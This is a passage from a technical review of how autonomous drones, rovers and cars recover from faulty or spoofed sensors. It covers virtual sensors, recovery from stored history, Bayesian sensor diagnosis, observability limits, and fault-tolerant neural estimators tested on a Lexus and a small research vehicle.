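| Gyroscope | Takes the predicted rotation rates |
| Satellite positioning | Takes the predicted position and velocity |
| Accelerometer | Divides the change in predicted velocity over several samples by the time between them |
| Barometer | Calculates the air pressure at the predicted altitude, which falls by about 0.1% for a climb of 10 metres |
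| Magnetometer | Takes the predicted heading and compares it with the heading calculated from the magnetic field |

The sensors tilt with the vehicle, so the module also has to convert between directions relative to the ground and directions relative to the vehicle.

### Correcting for model error and wind

These predictions contain errors even when every sensor works. Calculating acceleration from small changes in velocity amplifies noise, and the physical accelerometer is also noisy, so the module smooths both signals before comparing them.

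Small errors in the model also add up, because each prediction starts from the one before. To stop this drift, the module divides time into short windows and resets the virtual sensor to the physical sensor's reading at the start of each one. Choi and colleagues make the window as long as the largest time lag between the two sensors' signals in their logs. On the 3DR Solo, a commercial drone whose control loop runs every 2.5 milliseconds, the window is 230 readings, or 575 milliseconds.

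Wind pushes a drone in ways the model leaves out. To correct for this, the module averages the difference between the physical and virtual sensor readings over one window and subtracts this average from the predictions in the next. This works if the wind stays about the same for two windows in a row, which Choi and colleagues consider likely over half a second.

### Switching over and back

Within each window, the module adds up the size of the residuals:

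r = sum of |reading − corrected prediction|

If r exceeds a threshold, the virtual sensor takes over completely. Choi and colleagues set the threshold by adding a margin to the largest sum in any window of their fault-free logs.

Summing makes the module tolerant of single outliers but sensitive to lasting errors. If the threshold for a gyroscope is 230 degrees per second, an average of 1 for each of the 230 readings in the window, one reading that is 100 too high doesn't trigger recovery. A constant error of 5 triggers it after 47 readings, or about 0.12 seconds. A constant error of 0.9 never triggers it, because it adds up to only 207 over the window. A longer window catches smaller errors, but it also gives the model more time to drift and cause false activations.

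The module keeps comparing the physical and virtual sensors during recovery. It returns to the physical sensor once r has stayed below a second, lower threshold for a set number of checks. With a single threshold, the controller's input would jump back and forth between the two sensors whenever r hovered around that threshold. The published pseudocode mistakenly resets r to zero only outside recovery. Because r is a sum of absolute values, it can't shrink without a reset, so a working version must also reset it during recovery.

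Handing back control can also fail because the module does not reset the virtual sensor during recovery. The virtual sensor's predictions can then drift so far that the module rejects the physical sensor even after it works again. The Kalman filter in cruise control has the same problem.

### How a slow fault gets through the reset

The reset keeps errors in the model from building up, but it also copies errors from the physical sensor into the model. If a position reading drifts by 10 centimetres per second, the error grows by less than 6 centimetres in one window, too little to trigger recovery. The next reset copies the false position into the virtual sensor, and the sum starts again from zero. After a minute the reading is wrong by 6 metres, although the two sensors have never differed by more than 6 centimetres. The wind correction also hides the fault, because it treats the steady difference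 as wind and subtracts it. The vehicle's movement doesn't reveal the fault either, because the controller steers until the false position matches the planned path, which is what the model expects.

Choi and colleagues saw part of this on a real rover. They gave it a position that was off by about a metre and kept the error below the threshold while the rover drove straight. The rover gradually drifted to the right of its path. The module detected the error only when the rover made a sharp turn that the false signal did not follow closely enough. The virtual sensor then stopped the drift but could not undo the displacement that had already built up.

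### What the tests measured

Choi and colleagues tested the module on four simulated vehicles and two real ones, the 3DR Solo and a small ground vehicle called Erle-Rover. The Solo has 12 sensors, including three gyroscopes. They created all the faults by adding code that changed the sensor readings on their way to the controller. Running every virtual sensor increased the control loop's running time by at most 8.8%.

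They count a recovery as successful if

|actual state − predicted state| ≤ ε for k seconds

One example criterion is an error of at most 3 metres for 10 seconds. This is deliberately modest because the module is only meant to keep the vehicle stable until it can land or a person can take over.

In 20 missions without faults and 20 with them, the chosen settings produced no false activations and missed no faults. With so few missions, the true rate of either kind of mistake could be as high as about 14%. On the Solo, the module recovered from every tested combination of faults in satellite positioning, barometers and gyroscopes. It also worked when two of the three gyroscopes were faulty, a case where a majority vote fails.

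How long the recovery lasted depended on the fault and the wind. In simulations, the vehicle stayed within 3 metres for at least 10 seconds in wind up to about 7 metres per second, but for much less time in wind above 9 metres per second. With all three gyroscopes faulty, recovery on the Solo lasted only about 3 seconds. Choi and colleagues extended it by blending the prediction with angles calculated from the accelerometers and magnetometers, so in this case the virtual sensor relied on healthy physical ones. For comparison, they cite studies in which drivers took about 3 to 7 seconds to resume control of a highly automated car.

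### Starting from readings made before the fault

A fault usually begins before the alarm, so the last reset may have copied a false reading. Later designs therefore store older readings and start the prediction from those.

*Recovery-by-Learning* (Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses two sliding windows of sensor readings. The first holds the newest readings for as long as the fault detector may need to raise an alarm, and the module does not yet treat them as reliable. Readings that leave the first window without an alarm enter the second, which holds the trusted history. If the detector needs up to 2 seconds and raises an alarm at second 30, the module predicts the present from readings made before second 28.

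Akowuah and colleagues tested recovery on a simulated rover cruising at 5 metres per second. Its speed reading suddenly became 4 metres per second too low, so the controller sped the rover up to about 9 metres per second. With recovery, a neural network predicted the speed from trusted earlier data, and the rover returned to 5 metres per second. The researchers also trained the network on recordings of a real car. Its predictions of engine speed and boost pressure closely matched the measurements, but they added no faults to that data.

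DeLorean, the system presented in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024), stores clean history differently. It records the vehicle's state in consecutive blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When the detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current block, starts from the previous one, and uses a motion model and the recorded control commands to calculate step by step how the vehicle has moved since. Dash and colleagues made the blocks longer than the longest time a slow fault had escaped their detector.

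That length does not guarantee a clean block, because a fault can begin near the end of one block and trigger the alarm in the next. In one of their simulations, the drone's blocks lasted 15.5 seconds. A slowly growing error began at second 10 and the detector raised the alarm at second 25, so the previous block already contained false data. The drone still recovered because the error was small and had moved it only 3.3 metres off its path. Discarding the 15.5 seconds before the alarm, as in Akowuah and colleagues' design, would have left only data from the first 9.5 seconds, before the fault began.

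Older data is safer but less useful, because the model has to predict further ahead. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by 5 metres after 10 seconds and 11 metres after 15. Slow faults require a long store of history, which makes the first replacement value less accurate.

### Replacing only the faulty sensors

DeLorean is designed mainly to identify faulty sensors and keep using the rest. Dash and colleagues compared it with an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, which ignores every sensor after an alarm and steers from stored history alone. In one flight with the earlier method, they corrupted a drone's satellite positioning and accelerometers during take-off. Because the method also ignored the working barometer, it did not detect that the drone had reached its target height of 10 metres, and the drone climbed to 18 metres. In a similar flight,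 DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path.

DeLorean's diagnosis looks for sudden jumps. For each quantity in the vehicle's state, it calculates two changes:

e₁ = |state now − state one step ago|

e₂ = |state two steps ago − state three steps ago|

If both changes exceed a limit δ, the quantity and the sensor that measures it are suspect. The limit is the median change in fault-free missions plus three standard deviations. Requiring two large changes keeps a single jolt from making a healthy sensor suspect. In 20 fault-free simulated flights in wind, DeLorean started recovery needlessly in one, while three simpler diagnosis methods each did so in three or four.

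However, this rule treats a stuck reading as healthy because the reading doesn't jump. Dash and colleagues tested false offsets added to the readings, but not stuck or missing readings.

A mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. The table shows the success rates in simulation. Each fault affected all sensors of a given type.

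| Faulty sensor types, out of five | Choi and colleagues' method | Ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

DeLorean's advantage over the method that ignores all sensors is largest when few sensors fail. With one faulty sensor type, DeLorean lengthened the mission by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the other method. With all five types faulty, it has no healthy sensor left to use, so the two perform the same. On four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of missions on average and caused no crashes.

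Choi and colleagues' method did far worse in these tests than in their own, where it recovered from every combination. Much of the difference may come from how each group defined success. Choi and colleagues wanted to keep a vehicle stable for about 10 seconds, while Dash and colleagues required it to finish the mission, and the faults lasted 20 to 30 seconds in the flights they describe in detail. Dash and colleagues' figures show that the method can't carry a vehicle through a long fault, but Choi and colleagues never claimed it could. Still, the 20% crash rate with a single faulty sensor type is a reason not to rely on the original, much smaller set of tests.

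### Keeping a probability for each sensor

DeLorean's diagnosis ends in a yes-or-no verdict on each sensor. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, instead keep a running probability π that each sensor is compromised and update it at every step. For one sensor and one alarm, the update is

new π = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

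where d is the chance of an alarm if the sensor is compromised and f is the chance of a false alarm. They assume a detector that misses 30% of attacks and has a false alarm rate below 5%, so d is 0.7 and f about 0.05. If a sensor starts with a probability of 10%, one alarm raises it to 61%. A second alarm raises it to 96%, but if the next step brings no alarm it falls to 33%.

The full method is more complicated because several sensors can contribute to one estimate. If a camera and a wheel sensor both measure position, an alarm about the position could mean that either or both are compromised. The method evaluates every combination of healthy and compromised sensors, and it accounts for the fact that alarms tend to come in runs. When it classifies a sensor as compromised, it switches that sensor off, goes back to a stored earlier state and recalculates the current state without it.

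If the probability that the sensor is healthy stays close to 50%, the controller can also test it by applying a force that would produce clearly different readings from a healthy sensor and a faulty one, while keeping the predicted movement within safe limits. The controller then checks which of the two predictions better fits the next reading.

Andersson and Dán tested this only in simulation, on a cart that balances a pole and has a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. Each run lasted 10 seconds and failed if the pole fell. One comparison method relied on prediction alone during an attack and even received a signal when the attack ended. In the longer attacks it failed in all 50 runs, because small errors grow quickly when balancing a pole. The new method failed much less often because it kept using the unaffected sensors.

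The calculation treats the sensors' faults as independent, on the grounds that a powerful attacker could target any of them. This assumption is poorly suited to a car in fog, where a camera fault should make a LiDAR fault seem more likely.

### How many faulty sensors a vehicle can correct

All these methods need enough uncorrupted information to detect the false readings. Control theorists have worked out how much is enough in an idealized case with a perfect linear model, no noise, and corrupted sensors that can output anything.

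The result builds on observability. A system is observable if a series of readings is enough to work out its complete state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that the readings determine the true state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves results of the same form for some nonlinear systems. Some papers, such as *Secure State Estimation* (2015), count the sensors that remain instead of those removed, so the numbers in their definitions differ.

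The factor of two comes from having two groups of sensors to exclude. Suppose two different states could explain the same readings, one if some group of s sensors is wrong and the other if another group of s is wrong. All the other sensors are right under both explanations, so they must read the same in either state. If those sensors are enough to distinguish any two states, only one explanation is possible.

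Three speed sensors make the limit concrete. The car's true speed is 20 metres per second.

| Corrupted sensors | Readings | Explanations with at most that many corrupted sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 25 | Only 20 |
| 2, which agree on a false value | 20, 25, 25 | Both 20 and 25 |

With one corrupted sensor, the condition requires that the speed remain observable after any two sensors are removed, and it does because the remaining sensor still measures speed. With two corrupted sensors, the condition would require removing four sensors, but there are only three. The readings then fit a true speed of 20 with two bad sensors just as well as a true speed of 25 with one, and a majority vote picks 25, which is wrong. In general, no method can guarantee the right answer once half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

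A healthy majority of sensors is necessary but not always sufficient, because the sensors may measure different things. For example, a car might have one satellite positioning receiver and two speed sensors. If only the receiver is wrong, two of the three sensors are healthy. But removing the receiver and one speed sensor leaves a single speed sensor, which can't show where the car is. A constant error in the receiver's position therefore looks the same as the car being in a different place.

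*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) expresses the same condition in terms of the number of sensors. Errors in q sensors can be corrected only if, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors give different readings at some point during the measurement. In the example, two cars at different places but with the same speed give different readings in only one sensor, and correcting one fault requires at least three.

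Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that this condition is too strict and that s-sparse observability is enough, even when more than half of the sensors are corrupted. But the theorem behind this claim proves only that the true state is among a set of candidates, one calculated for each possible set of s corrupted sensors. For the readings 20, 25 and 25, the candidates are 20 and 25, and the theorem doesn't show which is correct.

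Liu selects candidates that either agree with each other or move as the model predicts. Both methods can fail if the false readings are consistent, which Liu acknowledges but considers very hard for an attacker to arrange. Ordinary faults can also produce consistent false readings. If a workshop enters the wrong tyre size, every wheel sensor gives a speed that is wrong by the same percentage, and at a steady speed the false values fit the motion model perfectly. Liu's methods may recover the state in many cases where the stricter condition fails, but they don't guarantee recovery from every fault.

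Noise and model error weaken even the guarantee for a few faulty sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that the 2s condition allows exact recovery only without noise or model error. In practice, a module has to tolerate some disagreement between healthy sensors, so it can miss a false reading within that tolerance. Suppose two wheel sensors differ by 1 metre per second, and the module checks them against the speed calculated from two satellite positions taken a second apart. If each position may be wrong by 1 metre, the calculated speed may be wrong by 2 metres per second, so it can't show which wheel sensor is right.

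The limit also assumes that the module has no prior information about the state. Fawzi and colleagues note that such information could narrow the possibilities, but they don't pursue the idea. Virtual sensors use this kind of information, which is how Choi and colleagues could recover even with every gyroscope faulty. In the example with readings of 20, 25 and 25, suppose that clean stored data gives a speed of 20 half a second ago and that the car can accelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Its speed is now at most 22, so 25 must be false. If the stored speed were 1.25 seconds old, the car could have reached 25, and the stored speed would no longer show which value is false.

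### From drones and rovers to cars

The method transfers best to sensors that measure a car's own motion. The car's computer has access to the steering and braking commands, so engineers can fit a similar model to data from recorded drives. The windows, the two thresholds and the store of clean history would work the same way.

A drone's recovery can count as successful even with a position error that would take a car out of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on either side. Choi and colleagues' example allows an error of 3 metres, and Dash and colleagues allow 10 metres. Higher speed also leaves less time to correct an error. If the replacement heading is wrong by 1 degree, a rover at 5 metres per second moves 85 centimetres sideways in almost 10 seconds, while a car at 30 metres per second does so in 1.6 seconds.

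A car's surroundings can also change faster than the corrections allow for. Choi and colleagues assume that wind stays the same from one half-second window to the next. In one window of 575 milliseconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 17 metres, which can take it from dry road onto ice. A model fitted to dry roads then overestimates the braking, as the car-following model does. The wheel sensors' readings may match and still give the wrong speed for the car, because all four wheels can lock or spin together. More wheel sensors would not help, since they would measure the same slipping wheels.

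The biggest difference is that a car also has to track what other drivers are doing. Dash and colleagues assume that there are no obstacles in the vehicle's path, so a drone can keep to its planned route using predictions of its own movement, and hover or land if those predictions become unreliable. A virtual radar on a car would have to get information about other drivers from another sensor that can detect them.

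## A race-prepared Lexus driven on an estimated sideslip angle

On the drones and rovers, each virtual sensor ran in the background until a physical sensor failed. Driving a car also requires some quantities that no sensor on the car measures, so a virtual sensor has to supply them all the time. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate one such quantity, the sideslip angle, even when an input reading is faulty. They then tested it on a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself using the estimate.

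### What the sideslip angle measures

A car in a bend doesn't travel exactly where it points. The sideslip angle β is the angle between the two directions:

β = arctan(lateral speed / forward speed)

Lateral speed is how fast the car moves sideways relative to its own body. A lateral speed of 1 metre per second gives a sideslip angle of 1.9 degrees at a forward speed of 30 metres per second, and 11 degrees at 5 metres per second. The angle becomes unreliable when the car is almost stationary. At 1 metre per second, an error of 0.1 metres per second in lateral speed changes it by almost 6 degrees, so Brandt and colleagues removed all data recorded below that speed.

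Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car turns more or less sharply than it should. The sideslip angle helps determine when and how hard to brake them. *Combining Model-Based and Data-Driven Observer Designs for Sideslip Angle Estimation* (Repka, Gratzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the angle as a key indicator of stability, because a high value may mean the car is starting to slide.

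Measuring it directly is expensive. According to Da Lio, Piccinini and Biral (2023), in *Robust and Sample Efficient Estimation of Vehicle Lateral Velocity Using Neural Networks*, lateral speed can be measured only with optical sensors or two-antenna satellite receivers, which cost too much for most commercial vehicles. Cheaper sensors provide it indirectly. On a flat road,

change in lateral speed per second = lateral acceleration − forward speed × yaw rate

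The yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis, in radians per second. In a steady bend at 30 metres per second with a yaw rate of 0.2, both terms on the right are 6 metres per second squared and cancel. If the accelerometer reads 2% too high, the calculated lateral speed is off by 0.12 metres per second after one second and by 1.2 after ten, when the error in the sideslip angle reaches 2.3 degrees. A road banked by 3 degrees causes an error about four times as large, because the accelerometer also registers part of gravity. A neural network can learn to estimate the angle from many sensors, using recordings from a car that carries the expensive equipment.

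### Learning to restore corrupted readings

In their tests on recorded data, Brandt and colleagues gave the network one second of readings at a time, or 220 numbers from 11 sensor channels at 20 readings a second. The channels are the steering wheel angle, throttle, brake, engine speed, yaw rate, forward and lateral acceleration, and vertical acceleration at the four corners of the chassis. They rescaled each channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

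The first stage of training, called pretraining, doesn't use any measurements of sideslip. A program corrupts about a tenth of the numbers in each one-second sample, in stretches long enough to cover a whole channel on average. It divides the samples into three equal groups and corrupts each group differently:

| Corruption | What the program does to the chosen readings |
|---|---|
| Mean value | Replaces them with the channel's average |
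| Offset | Adds one constant per channel, chosen at random between −3 and 3 standard deviations |
| Noise | Adds a new random number to each reading, with a standard deviation equal to the channel's own |

The network receives the corrupted sample without any marker of where the corruption is. Its first part, the encoder, is a transformer that turns each of the 20 time steps into 512 numbers. A second part, the pretraining head, converts these numbers back into 220 readings. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

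L = Σᵢ (1/|Mᵢ|) Σ (x − x̂)²

Here i is the type of corruption, Mᵢ is the set of readings corrupted in that way, and |Mᵢ| is the number of readings in that set. The inner sum runs over the readings in Mᵢ, where x is the original reading and x̂ is the network's restored one. The loss is the average squared error for each type of corruption, added up over the three types. If the original readings are 0.5 and 0.7 and the network returns 0.4 and 0.9, the average squared error is 0.025.

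To restore a channel, the network has to learn how the channels relate. In a bend, for example, steering wheel angle, lateral acceleration and yaw rate normally rise together. If the first two indicate a sharp left turn and the measured yaw rate is zero, the yaw rate measurement is probably wrong.

The loss covers only the corrupted readings. Brandt and colleagues took this approach from language and image models, where it keeps a network from wasting capacity on copying intact inputs. But it also means pretraining doesn't penalize the network for changing a correct reading.

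In the second stage, the researchers discard the pretraining head and freeze the encoder's parameters. They attach a small new head that turns the encoder's output into the estimate, a single number, and train only this head, using recordings that include the correct answer. Freezing prevents the encoder from losing its tolerance of faults while the head learns from fault-free data. They also train a baseline with the same architecture directly on the correct answers, without pretraining.

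### Tolerating a fault without detecting it

This design has no fault detector, fault isolation or gate. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in software-controlled machines, describes fault-tolerant controllers, which reweight sensors or switch to backups once they detect a fault, and robust controllers, which tolerate disturbances up to some limit. Brandt and colleagues' network is closer to a robust controller. Skand, Pandit and colleagues take a similar approach with robots in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (2025), training the control policy to withstand lost sensors instead of recovering the missing values.

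Brandt and colleagues' network has no detector, so even a small disagreement between channels can affect the estimate, and there is no delay while an alarm builds up. Choi and colleagues did use a detector, and their rover drifted off its path because a position error stayed just below the alarm level.

The network also avoids resets that copy a slow fault into the virtual sensor. It calculates each estimate from only the latest second of readings, so errors in earlier estimates don't carry over. A sensor that drifts for several minutes has an almost constant offset within any single second, and pretraining covers constant offsets. But the faulty channel's readings still have to be inconsistent with the others. If several channels drift together in a way that fits normal driving, one second of data contains no sign of the fault.

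### Tests on recorded races

The recordings came from a 1963 Corvette Grand Sport that expert drivers raced on two tracks in 2013. Brandt and colleagues trained a network on five files from one track and tested it on a sixth from the same track and five from the other. The network estimated lateral speed, which can be combined with a known forward speed to calculate the sideslip angle.

The researchers excluded a file in which the car spun, so the tests don't show how the network performs in a spin, when the sideslip angle is largest and a correct estimate is most useful. The second track was new to the network, but the car was the same.

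The researchers corrupted one channel at a time. Three of the four fault types had appeared in pretraining, though the offset was now only one standard deviation and the noise was less than half as strong as before. The fourth, which doubled the signal, was new to the network.

Without faults, the pretrained network was more accurate than the baseline on the familiar track and about equal on the new one. It had the smallest errors of the three networks under offsets but improved only slightly on the baseline under noise. A third network, pretrained only on mean values, did best when the fault was also a mean value. With an offset on the new track, however, this narrower pretraining made it less accurate than the baseline, which had no pretraining.

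The network pretrained on all three corruptions also handled the doubled signal well. Doubling a reading that hardly changes within a second is almost the same as adding a constant offset, which was one of the three corruptions. Brandt and colleagues rely on this similarity when they use offsets to stand in for drift, outliers, clipping and scaling. They note that longer samples or slower sampling might require pretraining on more types of fault. When they tried different combinations of the three corruptions, the networks pretrained without offsets had more variable errors under both offsets and scaling.

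A stuck sensor may freeze at its latest reading, and it usually won't stop at its long-run average, the value used in the mean-value test. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) similarly tested camera-guided robots on a different fault from the one used in training. Training with occasional black images raised task success with a frozen overview camera from 2.7% to 53.0%, and with a frozen wrist camera from 0% to 30.0%. The training helped, but the robots still failed about half the time or more.

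### A harder test and stronger competitors

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, testing nine estimators on nine sets of recordings. Three of the sets came from races and had 22 sensor channels each. The researchers applied ten types of fault to one channel at a time, at 20 strengths. The strongest offset was three standard deviations.

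The table shows typical errors in lateral speed, in metres per second, on the 2013 Monterey recordings. The middle column averages over all types and strengths of fault. The last column covers only the case where a perfect detector finds the faulty channel and the software replaces its readings with their average.

| Estimator | No fault | Undetected fault | Detected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without protection | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
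| Transformer pretrained on corrupted readings | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Transformer trained with randomly missing channels | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CatBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Pretraining reduced the error under faults but raised it by about a third in normal driving, which did not happen in the 2025 tests. At 30 metres per second, the increase is less than a tenth of a degree of sideslip. Some of it may come from unequal tuning, because the researchers searched for the best settings for the unprotected transformer on each set of recordings but mostly reused the 2025 settings for pretraining.

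CatBoost had a lower average error than the pretrained transformer on all three sets of race recordings, with and without undetected faults. CatBoost has no special protection against faults, so pretraining looks less beneficial than a comparison between transformers alone would suggest.

The estimators rank differently when judged by their worst case instead of their average error. Brandt and colleagues recorded the weakest fault that made each estimator no better than always guessing the average lateral speed, which gives an error of about 0.64 metres per second on the Monterey recordings. On the race recordings, CatBoost became no better than this guess at 10% to 15% of the maximum fault strength, and the unprotected transformer did at 5%, the lowest strength tested. The pretrained transformer stayed better than the guess at every strength tested. These percentages may overstate how fragile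 the other estimators are, because a stuck sensor loses all its information even at the lowest strength. Still, one fault that ruins the estimate is more dangerous for a car than a slightly higher average error.

Another option, suggested by the last column, is to detect the faulty channel and replace it with its average. The third transformer learned to work with missing channels, so this replacement raised its error by only 1% to 2% on the race recordings, compared with 6% to 11% for the pretrained transformer. Across all nine sets, the average increases were 3.4% and 20.8%, respectively. But the third transformer was already less accurate before the replacement, so the two had almost the same error on the Monterey recordings afterward. If the detector misses the fault, the third transformer has the largest error in the table.

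The benefits of pretraining also depend on the kind of data. For heart rate measured at the wrist, the pretrained transformer had an error of 15.5 beats per minute without any fault, more than twice that of the unprotected transformer. Stuck sensors were the hardest fault on average across the nine estimators. The pretrained transformer handled them best, but its error still rose by 46% on average.

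### Driving the Lexus

Brandt and colleagues tested the network on a real car, a 2019 Lexus LC 500, with an existing racing controller. The car drove itself along a planned path on a skidpad, a large paved area for testing how cars handle, with track limits that existed only in software. The network estimated the sideslip angle from the car's other sensors, and the controller used the estimate as feedback. In this closed-loop test, a wrong estimate could change the car's path and therefore its next sensor readings.

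The researchers first tested faults while the sideslip estimate had no influence on the driving. Faults in wheel speed, steering angle, yaw rate and forward speed affected the estimate most. For the main comparison, they corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time with heavy noise, an offset or the channel's average.

In the first attempt with the baseline, the safety driver had to intervene after a few seconds of autonomous driving. In the second attempt, the baseline's estimate varied more under noise and sometimes jumped away from the true angle. The offset in wheel speed caused a large, lasting error in the estimate. The car's path became unstable, and the car crossed the virtual track limits. With the pretrained network, the estimate stayed accurate under the same faults and the car followed a stable path.

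Replacing the wheel speed with its average hardly affected even the baseline, possibly because the car was already driving close to the average speed in the training data. In that case, the replacement would have barely changed the reading.

Losing a wheel speed sensor is also a favourable case, since the other three wheels still provide similar readings. With the pretrained network, the car remained stable under faults in steering angle and yaw rate too, but its path became unstable under faults in forward speed. The baseline's estimates were even worse in that case, but Brandt and colleagues only calculated them in parallel and did not use them to control the car. This result therefore shows that pretraining reduced the estimation error, but not that it made the car safe to drive.

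A likely reason is that lateral speed is calculated using forward speed. In the bend at 30 metres per second, a speed reading that is 10% too low reduces forward speed times yaw rate from 6 to 5.4 metres per second squared. The calculation then shows lateral speed growing by 0.6 metres per second every second, as if the car were starting to slide. The wheel sensors could reveal the error if the tyres rolled without slipping, but tyres slip near the limit of grip.

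Brandt and colleagues point out that their loss weights every channel and every type of fault equally, and suggest giving more weight to the ones that matter most. This would help if the other channels contain enough information to work out the forward speed. Otherwise, the network needs another source of speed data.

The researchers could not have predicted this failure from the tests on recorded data, because the 11 channels from the Corvette included neither forward speed nor wheel speed, and they measured only the error in lateral speed. The Lexus test is stronger evidence about driving, but the comparison with the baseline used very few runs, with one car and artificial faults, so it can't show how often either network would fail.

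### No replacement reading to inspect

When Choi and colleagues' module replaces a gyroscope reading, an engineer can compare the replacement with the original. Brandt and colleagues' network outputs only the sideslip angle. If a wheel-speed sensor fails, the network may compensate for the error, but it doesn't output a corrected wheel speed, so other systems that use the sensor, such as anti-lock brakes, still receive the faulty reading.

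A fault that the network tolerates can also go unnoticed. Unless another system detects it, nobody repairs the sensor and nothing prompts the car to slow down. If a second sensor then fails, the car has even less information left. The pretrained network had lower errors than the baselines when several sensors failed at once, but Brandt and colleagues list coupled faults among the cases that need more study. The network also gives no measure of uncertainty with its single output, even during a forward-speed fault.

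Keeping the pretraining head could make such faults visible. Because the encoder stays frozen, the old head could run alongside the new one and keep restoring readings. Subtracting these from the actual readings would give a residual for each sensor. But the pretraining loss excluded uncorrupted readings, so the restored values for healthy sensors could be inaccurate and cause false alarms. Engineers would have to measure these errors on fault-free drives before choosing a threshold. In related work on robots that handle objects, *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) tested whether a network's reconstruction error could reveal which sensor was corrupted.

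Another option is to check the final estimate. In *An Unscented Kalman Filter-Informed Neural Network for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation* (2023), a network sends its estimate of the sideslip angle to a Kalman filter as if it were a measurement, along with settings for the uncertainty of the filter's motion model. The filter predicts the angle from a simple physical model of the car, and engineers can raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the network's estimate and the filter's prediction, is too large. The check is weaker if the filter and the network share a faulty input, such as forward speed from the same sensor, because both can then produce the same wrong angle.

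## Correcting a camera's distance reading only when LiDAR disagrees

Brandt and colleagues' network tolerated faults, but in the harder of their two comparisons it was less accurate than an unprotected network when there were no faults. A gate can avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving healthy readings unchanged. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) presents a gate for a depth camera, which measures a distance for every pixel. Its Resilient Autonomous Car Framework corrects the camera's distance to an obstacle only when LiDAR gives a different one.

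They tested it on a research vehicle. According to *QCar 2*, the product page of its maker, Quanser, the vehicle is a tenth the size of a car, measures 39 centimetres long and weighs 2.7 kilograms. The obstacle in the tests was a stop sign. A neural network finds the sign in the camera image, and the software takes the median distance of the sign's pixels. The LiDAR scans a single plane. The software groups the LiDAR returns into clusters and compares the camera's distance with that of the nearest cluster. If something else is nearer than the sign, the two sensors are measuring different objects.

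### A forecast and a small correction

The recovery module first forecasts the distance from recent readings, using a ready-made neural network with 120 million parameters. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) trained this network on artificial data and on real records of things such as electricity use, taxi rides and weather. The real records have at least five minutes between readings, while the QCar 2 supplies about 50 readings a second. Tsai and colleagues did not train the network further on driving data.

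For each future reading, Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles. A 90% quantile of 3.2 metres means a forecast 90% chance that the distance will be below 3.2 metres. The recovery module needs only an expected distance μ and a spread σ. Tsai and colleagues describe calculating these from forecast samples. Chronos-2 doesn't produce samples directly, but software can draw them from the quantiles.

A second, tiny network with 921 parameters then takes μ, σ, the latest camera reading and the camera's confidence in that reading, plus the vehicle's speed and similar data when available. This network, which the researchers call the delta head, outputs a correction Δ:

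corrected distance = camera reading + Δ

If the camera reads 3.0 metres and the forecast is 2.6, the head might output −0.3, for a corrected distance of 2.7 metres.

Tsai and colleagues trained the head towards four goals and measured what each one added. The table shows the root mean square error (presumably in metres) of the corrected distance on strongly corrupted recordings, before any gating.

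| Training goals | Error |
|---|---|
| Leave clean readings unchanged | 0.588 |
| The same, and keep corrections small | 0.393 |
| The same, and stay close to LiDAR when the sensors disagree | 0.366 |
| The same, and change at a rate that fits the vehicle's speed | 0.362 |

The speed goal uses the fact that a stationary sign gets closer exactly as fast as the vehicle drives towards it. At 2 metres per second and 50 readings a second, the distance should shrink by 4 centimetres between readings. Adding this goal to the other three reduced the error by only about 1%.

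### How disagreement sets the weight

The gate first converts the LiDAR range to the camera's scale:

aligned LiDAR distance = α × LiDAR range + β

The software fits α and β to high-confidence camera readings, or to data from a clean calibration drive, and then keeps them fixed for the run. If the camera reads 30 centimetres too long during calibration, β absorbs the error, and the gate later treats the wrong distance as normal.

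The gate then calculates the weight g:

residual = |camera reading − aligned LiDAR distance|

g = [(residual − τ_low) / (τ_high − τ_low)]^γ

output = (1 − g) × camera reading + g × corrected distance

The software replaces a fraction below 0 with 0 and one above 1 with 1 before applying the exponent γ. Tsai and colleagues don't give their thresholds, so assume that τ_low is 0.2 metres, τ_high is 0.6 metres and γ is 1. If the camera reads 3.0 metres and the aligned LiDAR distance is 2.6, the residual is 0.4 and g is 0.5. With a corrected distance of 2.7 metres, the output is

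0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.85 metres

A γ of 2 would lower the weight to 0.25 and give 2.925 metres.

LiDAR affects the weight, but its distance doesn't enter the output formula. Tsai and colleagues chose this design because using regression to calculate the camera's distance from the LiDAR range gave large errors and unstable results. They attribute these problems to the sensors' different geometry and to noise in locating the object. But the alignment formula is also a simple regression, so some of the same error probably enters the residual.

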